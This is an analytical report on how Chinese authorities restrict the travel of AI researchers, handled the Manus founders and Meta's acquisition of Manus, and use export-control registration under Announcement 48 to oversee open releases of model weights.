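In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of all restricted staff. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, adds that Beijing planned to put more people on the list over time.

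### Advice, company rules, approval and exit bans

News reports often call all of these measures travel bans, but they come from different people and have different legal force.

| Measure | Who imposes it | Reported example | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officials, informally | Warnings about the United States, 2025 | None, and ignoring it is not an offence |
| Employer's rule | The company | Passports held by High-Flyer, 2025 | At most the employee's agreement |
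| Approval requirement | Government agencies | Selected AI staff, 2026 | Secrecy law for some posts; otherwise unclear |
| Exit ban | A court or government body, through border officers | Two Manus founders, 2026 | Exit and Entry Administration Law |

A private employer has no general power to take someone's passport. China's Passport Law forbids unlawful seizure and lets courts, police and certain other state bodies impound passports in cases they handle. An employee may hand one over voluntarily, though refusing could end a career at DeepSeek. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that failing to return a passport to an employer is an internal matter, whereas border officers enforce an exit ban only after an authority has imposed it and notified them.

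An approval requirement can have a firmer basis in China's secrecy law, under which people in posts that handle state secrets need permission to go abroad. Officials could apply that law to a private company's researchers if they classified the company's work as secret, but none of the reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba mentions such a decision. The requirement for families is harder to explain this way, since a researcher's child does not hold a post that handles state secrets.

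The State Council widened the formal grounds for exit bans in 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, Order 841, which took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the Ministry of Commerce and other central departments can bar citizens from leaving if they break rules on export control or technology transfer in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets no maximum length for these bans, whereas bans for the other offences in the article last from six months to three years.

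Song and Guan stress that Article 4 requires a violation, so officials can't use it against someone merely for working in AI or for a particular company. It also doesn't create a general system of exit approval. The authority must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but it may withhold both if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

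These conditions offer less protection than they seem to. Article 12 of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets central departments stop a citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define the new rules' terms vaguely and that outsiders would have to wait for cases to see how the rules worked (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) found no implementing rules and no reported use of the export-control ground by 6 November.

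### The Manus case

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company makes Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus launched in March 2025 and that the company recast itself as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China that summer. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) attributes the move partly to American investment restrictions and partly to a wish to reach foreign markets.

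Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. It did not disclose the price, but The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In January the Ministry of Commerce opened a review under rules on export control and technology transfer.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where both lived, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, the Financial Times reported on 25 March, citing three people. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays that account. They could still travel within China, according to Techweez (2026). No published order gives the legal grounds for the bans, which came almost six months before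 Order 841 took effect.

On 27 April the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told all parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the one-line statement did not name Meta or give reasons. The office that reviews foreign investment for security risks made the decision. Chinese regulators rarely reverse a completed deal (Quartz, 2026).

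Carrying out the order took about four months. Tom's Hardware reported that the founders discussed raising around $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back. In June, Tencent and two other early investors, HongShan and ZhenFund, were reportedly planning to buy back their shares from Meta at the original price. Manus was still under investigation for possible export-control violations in July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). In August, Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase.

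Manus resumed operating as an independent company under its founders at the start of September, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The company is building a product team for the Chinese market and advertised 17 jobs that day, all in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Neither announcement settles whether Xiao and Ji can travel abroad again.

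Quartz concludes that registering a company abroad does not protect a deal from Beijing if the people and technology came from China. That seems right for Manus, although the exit bans were only part of the pressure. Tencent and other Chinese investors had much to lose by resisting, and so did Meta, which gets about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China. It is impossible to separate the effect of keeping two founders in China from the effect of the formal order.

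Manus is the clearest known case of Chinese officials using restrictions on individuals in a dispute over where AI technology goes. That dispute concerned a sale, which the parties could largely undo by returning money and shares, although Tom's Hardware points out that no order could erase what Meta's engineers had learned in months of working with Manus. After an open release, officials could punish a founder by barring him from travelling, but they could not get the model's weights back.

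### Moving a company out of China

New rules on outbound investment have made the route Manus took riskier. The State Council approved them on 17 April 2026, ten days before the order against the Meta deal. They became publicly known in June and took effect on 1 July. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the rules define outbound investment more broadly than before and provide for supervision throughout the life of a project. The Jerusalem Post reports that the State Council can review overseas investments and transfers of assets on security grounds, order investors to sell their shares and fine those who disobey. The rules do not list the kinds of deal the State Council would forbid.

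If the founder of a Beijing startup sets up a parent company in Singapore and transfers the startup's patents and code to it, officials could now treat the transfer as an overseas investment that needs a security review, even without a foreign buyer. They could also keep the founder in China during the review. To do so under Article 4 of Order 841, they would have to find that the founder had broken export or technology-transfer rules, and moving code abroad without permission might count.

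Officials have also discouraged foreign ties in less formal ways. The Next Web reports that in late April the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies told companies including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance. It also reports that Moonshot and other startups with parent companies abroad were considering moving their legal home to mainland China, because offshore companies expected more trouble getting approval to list there. Moving would remove one legal obstacle to a Shanghai listing, but it would make a startup more dependent on the regulators who approve listings.

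The outbound investment rules do not appear to cover an ordinary open release. A developer that stays in Hangzhou and posts a free file on an American website has not bought anything abroad or moved its business there. The law on technology exports is more relevant.

### From holding people to stopping releases

A company that can credibly threaten to leave China can make officials weigh the loss of its jobs and technology before they give an order. That threat is much weaker if the founders and main researchers, and some of their families, need permission to travel. It was never very strong for DeepSeek or Alibaba, because their data centres, licences and most of their staff are in China. Travel limits matter more for a small startup whose main asset is a team of a few dozen people.

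Travel limits also keep people within reach of the state's other powers. A founder in Singapore who defied a halt order could lose Chinese customers and investors, but Chinese police could not easily question him, as they could within a day if he were in Beijing. The limits add less to the state's power over someone who already lives in Beijing and has no plans to leave. For most Chinese developers, they mainly preserve leverage that officials already had.

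Travel limits do not physically prevent the release of a model. A researcher without a passport can still upload the weights from an office in Hangzhou, and the people officials consider most important are likely to have access to the files. To stop them, officials would need to forbid the release and penalize anyone who disobeyed.

In 2026, officials restricted travel by some DeepSeek staff while allowing the company to release its models. Bloomberg's May article on the travel approval requirement named Alibaba and DeepSeek, and both published the weights of very large models in August. By late October, DeepSeek had also completed the new registration for open releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

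Order 841 could link travel bans to model releases. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting certain advanced AI technology. If officials treated an unregistered upload as a breach of technology-export rules and decided that it endangered technological security, they could bar the person responsible from leaving China. An engineer whose company asked them to post an unregistered model would then have a personal reason to refuse. But the ban would punish an export violation, so its force would depend on the registration rule.

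### Protecting secrets and keeping staff

Most commentators explain the travel limits as a way to protect secrets and stop foreign companies from hiring away China's best researchers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes them as a way to guard trade secrets. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that it was hardly surprising for China to hold on to its talent when American companies were paying sports-star salaries. The head of Qwen's coding models had left for Meta a few months earlier.

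The details of the rules mostly support this explanation. Officials select people by their importance, as they would if they were worried about poaching or leaks. The approval requirement covers both Alibaba, which keeps most of its largest models closed, and DeepSeek, which publishes its main models. Bloomberg's sources also said that preventing technology leaks was an important policy goal.

Anyone can download the engineers' models, but the weights reveal only part of what the engineers know. They don't include the training data, the records of failed experiments or the plans for the next model. A rival that hired a senior DeepSeek researcher could learn which methods the company had tried and abandoned, and save months of work. A government could therefore sensibly keep the researchers at home and let the weights go abroad, so the travel limits are poor evidence that Beijing wants to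 halt open releases.

A department that approves a founder's trips could delay one to apply pressure during a dispute over a model, even if the approval system was created for another purpose. The family requirement makes that pressure more personal, since a refusal could affect a child's studies abroad. No published report describes officials using travel permission this way to change a decision about releasing a model.

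The limits also risk driving away talent and money, which might restrain officials. Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they became important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that incentives matter more than punishment in keeping talent, according to Nusca. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Prior quotes, expects the broader exit controls to damage confidence and drive more money out of the country. If Beijing began using travel permission to punish companies for publishing models, young researchers would have another reason to leave while they could.

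## The legal power to stop a release

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has the legal power to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but the registration rule it introduced on 16 October 2026 does not by itself block publication. Companies must now register before they export advanced AI technology, and the ministry counts an open release as an export. It plans to license such releases automatically. To stop one, it would have to withdraw the automatic licence once the new rules are final, move the technology to the list of banned exports, or get the State Council's approval for a temporary ban.

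### How the Export Catalogue works

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology maintain the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export technologies outside the Catalogue freely but must register the contract. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists national security, the public interest and public morality among the grounds for prohibiting or restricting a technology. These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any powerful AI model.

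A separate State Council regulation sets out how to get a licence. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who consider the effect on trade while the science authorities examine the technology. The authorities have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which the exporter needs before it can hold substantive negotiations or sign a contract. After signing, the exporter applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days.

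This procedure is designed for a seller and a buyer, but a company that posts weights on Hugging Face does not know who will download them. The regulation defines a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The ministry evidently counts open-sourcing as an export, because it lists it among those that will receive an automatic licence. A lawyer could still argue that giving away a file is not trade, investment or cooperation.

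A company that exports a restricted technology without a licence, or exports a prohibited one, can lose its profits from the export and be fined one to five times that amount. Since a free download earns nothing directly, the fine might be very small. Other penalties would hurt more. The ministry can bar the company from exporting technology for up to three years, and prosecutors can bring charges such as smuggling or leaking state secrets. Under Order 841, officials can also stop the people responsible from leaving China.

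The Foreign Trade Law allows the ministry, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or ban the export of a specific technology even if the Catalogue does not list it. Technologies with both civilian and military uses fall under the Export Control Law, which similarly allows temporary controls for up to two years. If the leadership wanted a formal halt order within days, it would probably use one of these powers.

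### The TikTok precedent

On 28 August 2020 the ministries changed the Catalogue to restrict exports of several AI technologies, effective the same day. At the time, Microsoft and Oracle were competing to buy TikTok's American business, which President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell. The restricted technologies included software that analyses data to recommend content to individual users, which TikTok depends on.

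The ministries did not name ByteDance, but the new rules were clearly aimed at it. The next day the state news agency Xinhua published an interview with a trade professor, Cui Fan, who advised the company to consider suspending the talks. ByteDance promised to follow the rules and applied for an export licence in September. American courts then blocked Trump's orders, so the ministry never had to say publicly whether it would allow the sale.

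The ministries replaced the 2020 changes with a complete new Catalogue in December 2023 and kept the restriction on recommendation software. The restriction still mattered when the United States passed a law in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok. In September 2025 a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration said the two governments had agreed to an arrangement that included licensing TikTok's algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new American company.

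One entry in the Catalogue therefore gave Beijing a say in the sale for more than five years. ByteDance had much to lose in China if it ignored the rule, and no buyer would have wanted technology that the seller had exported illegally. But a sale takes months and needs a willing buyer, whereas a developer can publish model weights in an afternoon without anyone else's agreement. A licence requirement does little to stop a release unless officials learn about it beforehand.

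### What the 2023 AI rules cover

China's main rules on generative AI were designed to regulate public services, not the publication of weights. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the Chinese public.

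A company that only posted weights on Hugging Face would probably be exempt. The site has been blocked in mainland China since 2023, so the upload would be hard to describe as a service to the Chinese public. The case is less clear if the developer also posts the weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese equivalent. But the weights generate nothing until someone runs them, and whoever runs them for the public is the more obvious service provider.

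An older set of rules on synthetic media goes slightly further. 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that these rules cover technical supporters as well as the companies that run a service, and that both may have to file their algorithms. A developer might count as a technical supporter if another company built a Chinese chatbot on its open model. Even then, the filing would cover an algorithm used in China, and the regulator would not be deciding whether foreigners could download the weights.

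DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all run public services in China, so the Cyberspace Administration could still threaten to suspend a chatbot unless its developer cancelled a release. It seems to have relied on that kind of pressure when it told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders. Export law applies to the transfer of the weights themselves, so it would also cover a developer with no chatbot to suspend.

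### Proposals and private talks

By the spring of 2026, Chinese legal scholars were proposing to control open models according to how dangerous each one was. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject in May. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there. For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control.

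Huang Li, whose research is part of a project supported by China's National Social Science Fund, went further and proposed a negative list of models that no one could release openly. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a chemical or biological weapon, or whose parameters could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, so it could ban a small specialised model while allowing a much larger one. It could also become very strict over time, because many general-purpose models can already find software vulnerabilities and a literal reading might ban all of them.

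Neither proposal was government policy. The court's journal summarized the roundtable, but the judges did not adopt Chen's scheme, and a court cannot write export rules. The proposals are useful mainly because they show which options Chinese lawyers considered reasonable just before the ministries published their own.

MOFCOM was already discussing limits with the industry. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission also attended. Three people familiar with the meetings said the talks concerned foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two said the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models but might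 apply only to future ones.

One of the sources said officials had discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI startups. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model, built for cybersecurity work, against China. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies and that the possible controls extended to training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

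These meetings were probably consultations on the draft that the ministries published in October. Officials had begun preparing it in the first half of the year, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the drafters had kept changing the technical limits for AI as the industry developed, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has an interest in presenting the process as friendly to business, but the published draft is milder than what Reuters described in July, so the companies may well have won some concessions.

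### Announcement 48

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry jointly published Announcement 48 on the afternoon of Friday 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and requires companies to register exports of all 40 until the revised Catalogue takes effect. The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November, but the registration requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way.

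Companies have to register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. An open release fits the licensing category best, because an open licence permits people in every country to use the model. The foreign-control category covers deals like Meta's purchase of Manus.

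In a Q&A published the same day, a ministry spokesperson said that under the final rules, customers abroad could still use a restricted model through an API, app or website, because the technology would stay in China. Small versions that run on a user's own device would also be outside the rules. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but might get one automatically if it used its own cloud servers abroad instead.

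The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, which would let companies export almost as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. The financial magazine Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction between models that companies have already open-sourced and those they open-source in future.

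These two provisions give companies an odd incentive to publish their weights, because the draft makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to sell it privately to one foreign customer. If Zhipu wants to install a restricted model with private weights on a bank's servers in Malaysia, it needs a licence and officials can examine the deal. If Zhipu first publishes the weights under an automatic licence, the model becomes public technology and the bank can download it. Keeping strong models in China was therefore probably not the main aim of the officials who wrote the draft.

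The ministries' draft is also less strict than the scheme Chen proposed in May, which would have required frontier models to undergo a security assessment before release. The draft instead gives frontier models an automatic licence if they are open. But it follows his idea of separate tiers, and the ministries could later add an assessment without rebuilding the system.

The spokesperson described the announcement as a routine update that did not target any country, and the ministries have revised the Catalogue several times since 2001. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as the latest attempt to keep technology that matters to national security and to the rivalry with Washington. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the procedure is old but the ministries had never before used it to cover large language models by size and ability.

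### Which models the draft covers

The ministries set out the technical limits in an annex to the announcement. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through it item by item, and 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) reports more of the limits. The following entries matter most for AI developers.

| Technology | What the draft covers | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, by scale or ability | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Restricted |
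| Large models, by training data | Models trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Large models, by training data | Models trained on "core data" | Prohibited |
| Advanced agents | Systems that can, for example, reliably split a task into 20 or more steps | Restricted |
| Advanced agents for sensitive uses | Systems mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
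| Cybersecurity | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Computing clusters | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

Yuyuan Tantian gave nearly the same three limits for a model's scale and ability. Its post set two of them at more than 10^26 operations and more than 2 trillion parameters, while the annex uses "at least" for both. The post also omitted how to measure the third, a top-ten place. According to Token Runner, a note in the annex refers to the mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. 荣 explains that a model needs to meet only one of the three conditions.

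The limit on training operations will probably catch few open models that the other two miss. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^14) ≈ 10^26 operations

In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning, which now follows the initial training, requires more computation, but a model of this design can have trillions of parameters and still use well under 10^26 operations in training.

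The limit on parameters is easier to apply. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's ten best models, which would be enough to restrict it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already published their models' weights, so the exemption for public technology would cover all of these models except ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Token Runner is more cautious and points out that the ministry has not named any models.

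The top-ten test is the least predictable because a model can rank eighth in one evaluation and fifteenth in another. A model that qualifies in October may also have dropped out by January with no change to its weights, so a developer could avoid the restriction by waiting. Because exporters must judge for themselves whether the rule covers them, a cautious company will register whenever it is unsure.

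The Catalogue's entries for data and cybersecurity could let officials ban a model without another amendment. China's Data Security Law defines core data broadly, as data that affects national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Developers do not publish their full training data, so outsiders could not check an official's finding that a model was trained on core data. An official might also argue that a model good at writing malicious code contains a prohibited technology. The drafters probably had specialised hacking systems in mind, but general-purpose models can increasingly do the same work.

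### Kimi K3 as an example

The rule does not apply to Kimi K3 because Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven weeks before the announcement. It could have applied if the weights had still been private on 16 October.

Moonshot would first have to decide whether the draft covers K3. It clearly does, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the company would not need to calculate the training operations or check rankings. It would then log in to the ministry's system and enter details of itself and the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. Some of these questions make little sense for a free download, since the recipient is anyone who wants the file, the destination is the whole world and the price is zero. After registering, Moonshot could upload the weights.

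The position would change as the rules became stricter.

| Rule in force | What Moonshot must do | How the ministry could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration only, as now | Register before uploading | Put informal pressure on Moonshot, or get approval for a temporary ban |
| Final Catalogue with automatic licences | Apply for a licence that officials normally grant almost at once | Delay or refuse the licence, against its stated policy |
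| Final Catalogue without automatic licences | Apply for an ordinary licence | Refuse the licence after a review |
| Technology on the prohibited list | Keep the weights from going abroad | Enforce the ban |

If the ministry withdrew the automatic licence, even a successful ordinary application could take 45 working days (nine weeks). That would be a serious delay for a model whose value falls quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and another nine weeks would have roughly doubled the lag. Moonshot could reduce the delay by applying before it finished the model, but officials might not want to assess a model they could not yet test.

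Moving the technology to the prohibited list would end lawful open releases of such models. Moonshot might still share the weights with customers inside China, as some participants in the May roundtable suggested for the most sensitive models, but it could not post them on a website that foreigners can use. It is less clear whether Moonshot could keep selling API access abroad, because the spokesperson excluded API access from the rules for restricted models but did not mention prohibited ones. The same reasoning should apply to prohibited models, since the weights would stay in China, but a government worried enough to ban a model might also want to limit who could use it.

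Neither change would affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. The ministry could also tighten the rules for new models in smaller steps, for example by offering automatic licences only below a certain size or by requiring a cybersecurity test first. This would let it stop the few most capable models while other open releases continued.

### Can the ministry refuse a registration?

Announcement 48 does not give the ministry an express power to refuse a registration. It contains no approval step, decision deadline, grounds for rejection or penalty for failing to register. Token Runner stresses that registration is different from a licence. The ministry's spokesperson said registration is meant to show officials how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against potential risks.

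China's Administrative Licensing Law supports this reading. A ministry cannot create a new licence requirement just by publishing an announcement, and a registration that officials could reject at will would amount to a licence. But the ministry is in a stronger position than an agency acting alone. The spokesperson said the measure had been approved, without saying by whom, and cited the parts of the Foreign Trade Law that allow export restrictions. If the State Council approved the measure, a court would be very unlikely to side with a company that challenged a refusal.

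An official may be able to delay a release without refusing it. The official could leave the application marked as incomplete in the online system while somebody asks for more information about the recipient or the model's safety tests, or could telephone the founder and suggest waiting. A company that uploaded the weights anyway would defy the ministry that will soon decide on its licences.

Registration mainly gives the state advance notice. Before October, officials outside a company might have learned of a release when the file appeared on Hugging Face, too late to do anything about it. Now the company has to tell the ministry first, and the ministry can consult other departments or ask for a temporary ban while the weights are still private. This makes older forms of leverage more useful, including the informal instructions companies have obeyed in the past.

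In the same post that reassured the industry, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the system would help regulators identify and cut off particular transfers that could endanger national security. Its examples were illegal transfers and sensitive technology leaving China under cover of commercial cooperation, which sound more like the Manus deal than an open release. But officials could use the same information against either.

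### The first registrations

On the evening of 22 October, four working days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai (第一财经) repeated the news that night in *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), citing Yuyuan Tantian's post.

Some English-language reports made the registrations sound like official approvals. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas. In the Chinese post, the companies completed the registration and then the open-sourcing and overseas licensing. Officials could presumably withhold a right that was theirs to grant, but registration may only have required the companies to fill in a form.

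MiniMax confirmed in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration it needed to open-source certain models and license them overseas, according to 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The notice covered both recently released models and models the company expected to release. MiniMax had therefore told the ministry about some models before the public could download them, as the rule intends.

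The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. It comes from a single state-media account, and neither company had replied to Reuters when Stan's report appeared. The account doesn't make clear which DeepSeek technology the registration covered. It could have been a model or the software DeepSeek uses to run its models, which it had open-sourced that week.

These cases suggest that the ministry let companies register quickly in the first week, when it had strong reason to calm investors and developers. They are poor evidence of how it would treat a model that worried security officials. A company whose registration had stalled would also have little reason to announce it, so the public record overrepresents successful cases.

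Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November shows more about how the rule works in practice. Moonshot should have registered the model, because it is above the parameter limit and its weights were private when the rule took effect. Yuyuan Tantian did not mention Moonshot, and the company is not listed on a stock exchange, so it had no public shareholders to notify. Moonshot may have registered quietly, or the ministry may have overlooked the omission. In either case, the rule did not prevent the release of the strongest open-weight model in the world.

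Outsiders might also learn of a future refusal from a notice like MiniMax's. The company evidently thought its investors would want to know that it could keep releasing models, so it might have to tell them if it no longer could. Zhipu, which is also listed in Hong Kong, might have to do the same. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such duty to the public, so a problem with one of their registrations could remain secret for much longer.

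### Waiting for the final Catalogue

The ministries do not appear to have published the final Catalogue by early December 2026, three weeks after comments closed. Token Runner found neither a final version nor an amended draft when it checked the ministry's website on 28 October. Until the final version takes effect, companies have to register but do not need any of the new licences, including the automatic ones.

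Earlier revisions took much longer than three weeks. The ministries collected comments on one draft until late January 2023 and published the final version nearly eleven months later, on 21 December. Comments on the next revision, which dealt mainly with batteries and lithium, closed on 1 February 2025, and the final version followed five and a half months later, on 15 July. If the AI revision takes a similar time, it will appear between about the end of April and the middle of October 2027.

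The ministries could move faster, as they did over TikTok in 2020, but they may be in less of a hurry this time because they already learn from registration what companies plan to export. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now care most about whether clearer operating instructions will follow. For open releases, the most important point to clarify will be whether officials must grant an automatic licence to every complete application or may hold one back for review.

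## Why Beijing has let open releases continue

The October draft would grant open releases licences automatically, so the government currently prefers to let them continue. Its main reasons seem to be the foreign users and goodwill that open models win for China. The models also remain weaker than the best American ones, especially at cyberattacks, which keeps the risk of publishing them fairly low. A serious attack carried out with a Chinese model or a Chinese lead over the United States in AI could change Beijing's mind.

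### Webster's inference

Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who co-wrote the university's study of Chinese open models, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that officials must have considered the risk of open releases acceptable. The state can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, he reasons, but it did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

The inference also depends on the unstated premises that officials knew about each release in time to stop it and that someone with the authority to act made a decision. If either is false, the government may just have been slow, or its ministries may have disagreed.

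Officials clearly had time to act on Kimi K3. When Moonshot announced on 16 July that it would publish the weights by 27 July, the Ministry of Commerce had spent weeks discussing limits with other developers. British and American government testers published an assessment of the model's hacking ability four days before the weights came out. There is less evidence that officials had time to act on GLM-5.2 and the V4 preview, which came out earlier in the year, before companies had to give the ministry notice.

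It is harder to tell whether anyone made a decision. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, spoke to Chinese developers in Shanghai in July, and their leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Since the press was reporting possible restrictions at the time, Graylin suggested that officials had not told the developers, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that they were planning something narrower than a general ban. The October draft supports the last explanation, although officials may have argued before they settled on a narrower measure.

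Beijing may also have allowed the release of Kimi K3 without a Chinese assessment of its dangers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst writing in the same collection, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester of advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

In October, the Ministry of Commerce publicly said how it intends to treat open releases, which supports Webster's conclusion better than the government's earlier silence did. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, takes the draft as a sign that Beijing is allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them. Webster's conclusion applies only to models released so far, and officials could judge a stronger model differently.

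### What China gains from openness

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Luong estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

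The usual comparison of American and Chinese spending is less reliable. Cheung and Wang repeat Luong's figures for 2025, which are at least $350 billion for four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, a ratio of almost nine to one. But the Chinese companies Luong names do not include ByteDance, which buys large numbers of AI chips. Luong's footnote also gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which would reduce the ratio to about 3.6 to one.

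Open releases ease the chip shortage because other people supply the hardware. If a company in Brazil runs Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot gains a user without using chips it needs to train its next model. Outside developers may also improve the model at no cost to Moonshot. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to having too few chips. If it has adapted, official support could fade as Huawei and others produce more chips.

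Open models also help those chipmakers, which can use the weights to adjust their hardware and software to run a popular model well. This weakens Nvidia's advantage in software. In Shanghai, Triolo saw Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and other companies advertising chip clusters as ready for the leading Chinese models. But a developer can also give chipmakers its weights privately, as DeepSeek did when it gave Huawei early access to V4, so Beijing could keep most of this benefit without letting anyone abroad download the model.

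Government and military use also explains why Beijing wants weights to be available inside China, but not why it lets companies post them on Hugging Face. Cheung and Wang argue that ministries, banks and the armed forces need the weights so that they can run models offline, train them further on classified data and keep using them if a supplier cuts off access. However, they could get the weights under a private contract, as many of Zhipu's customers do.

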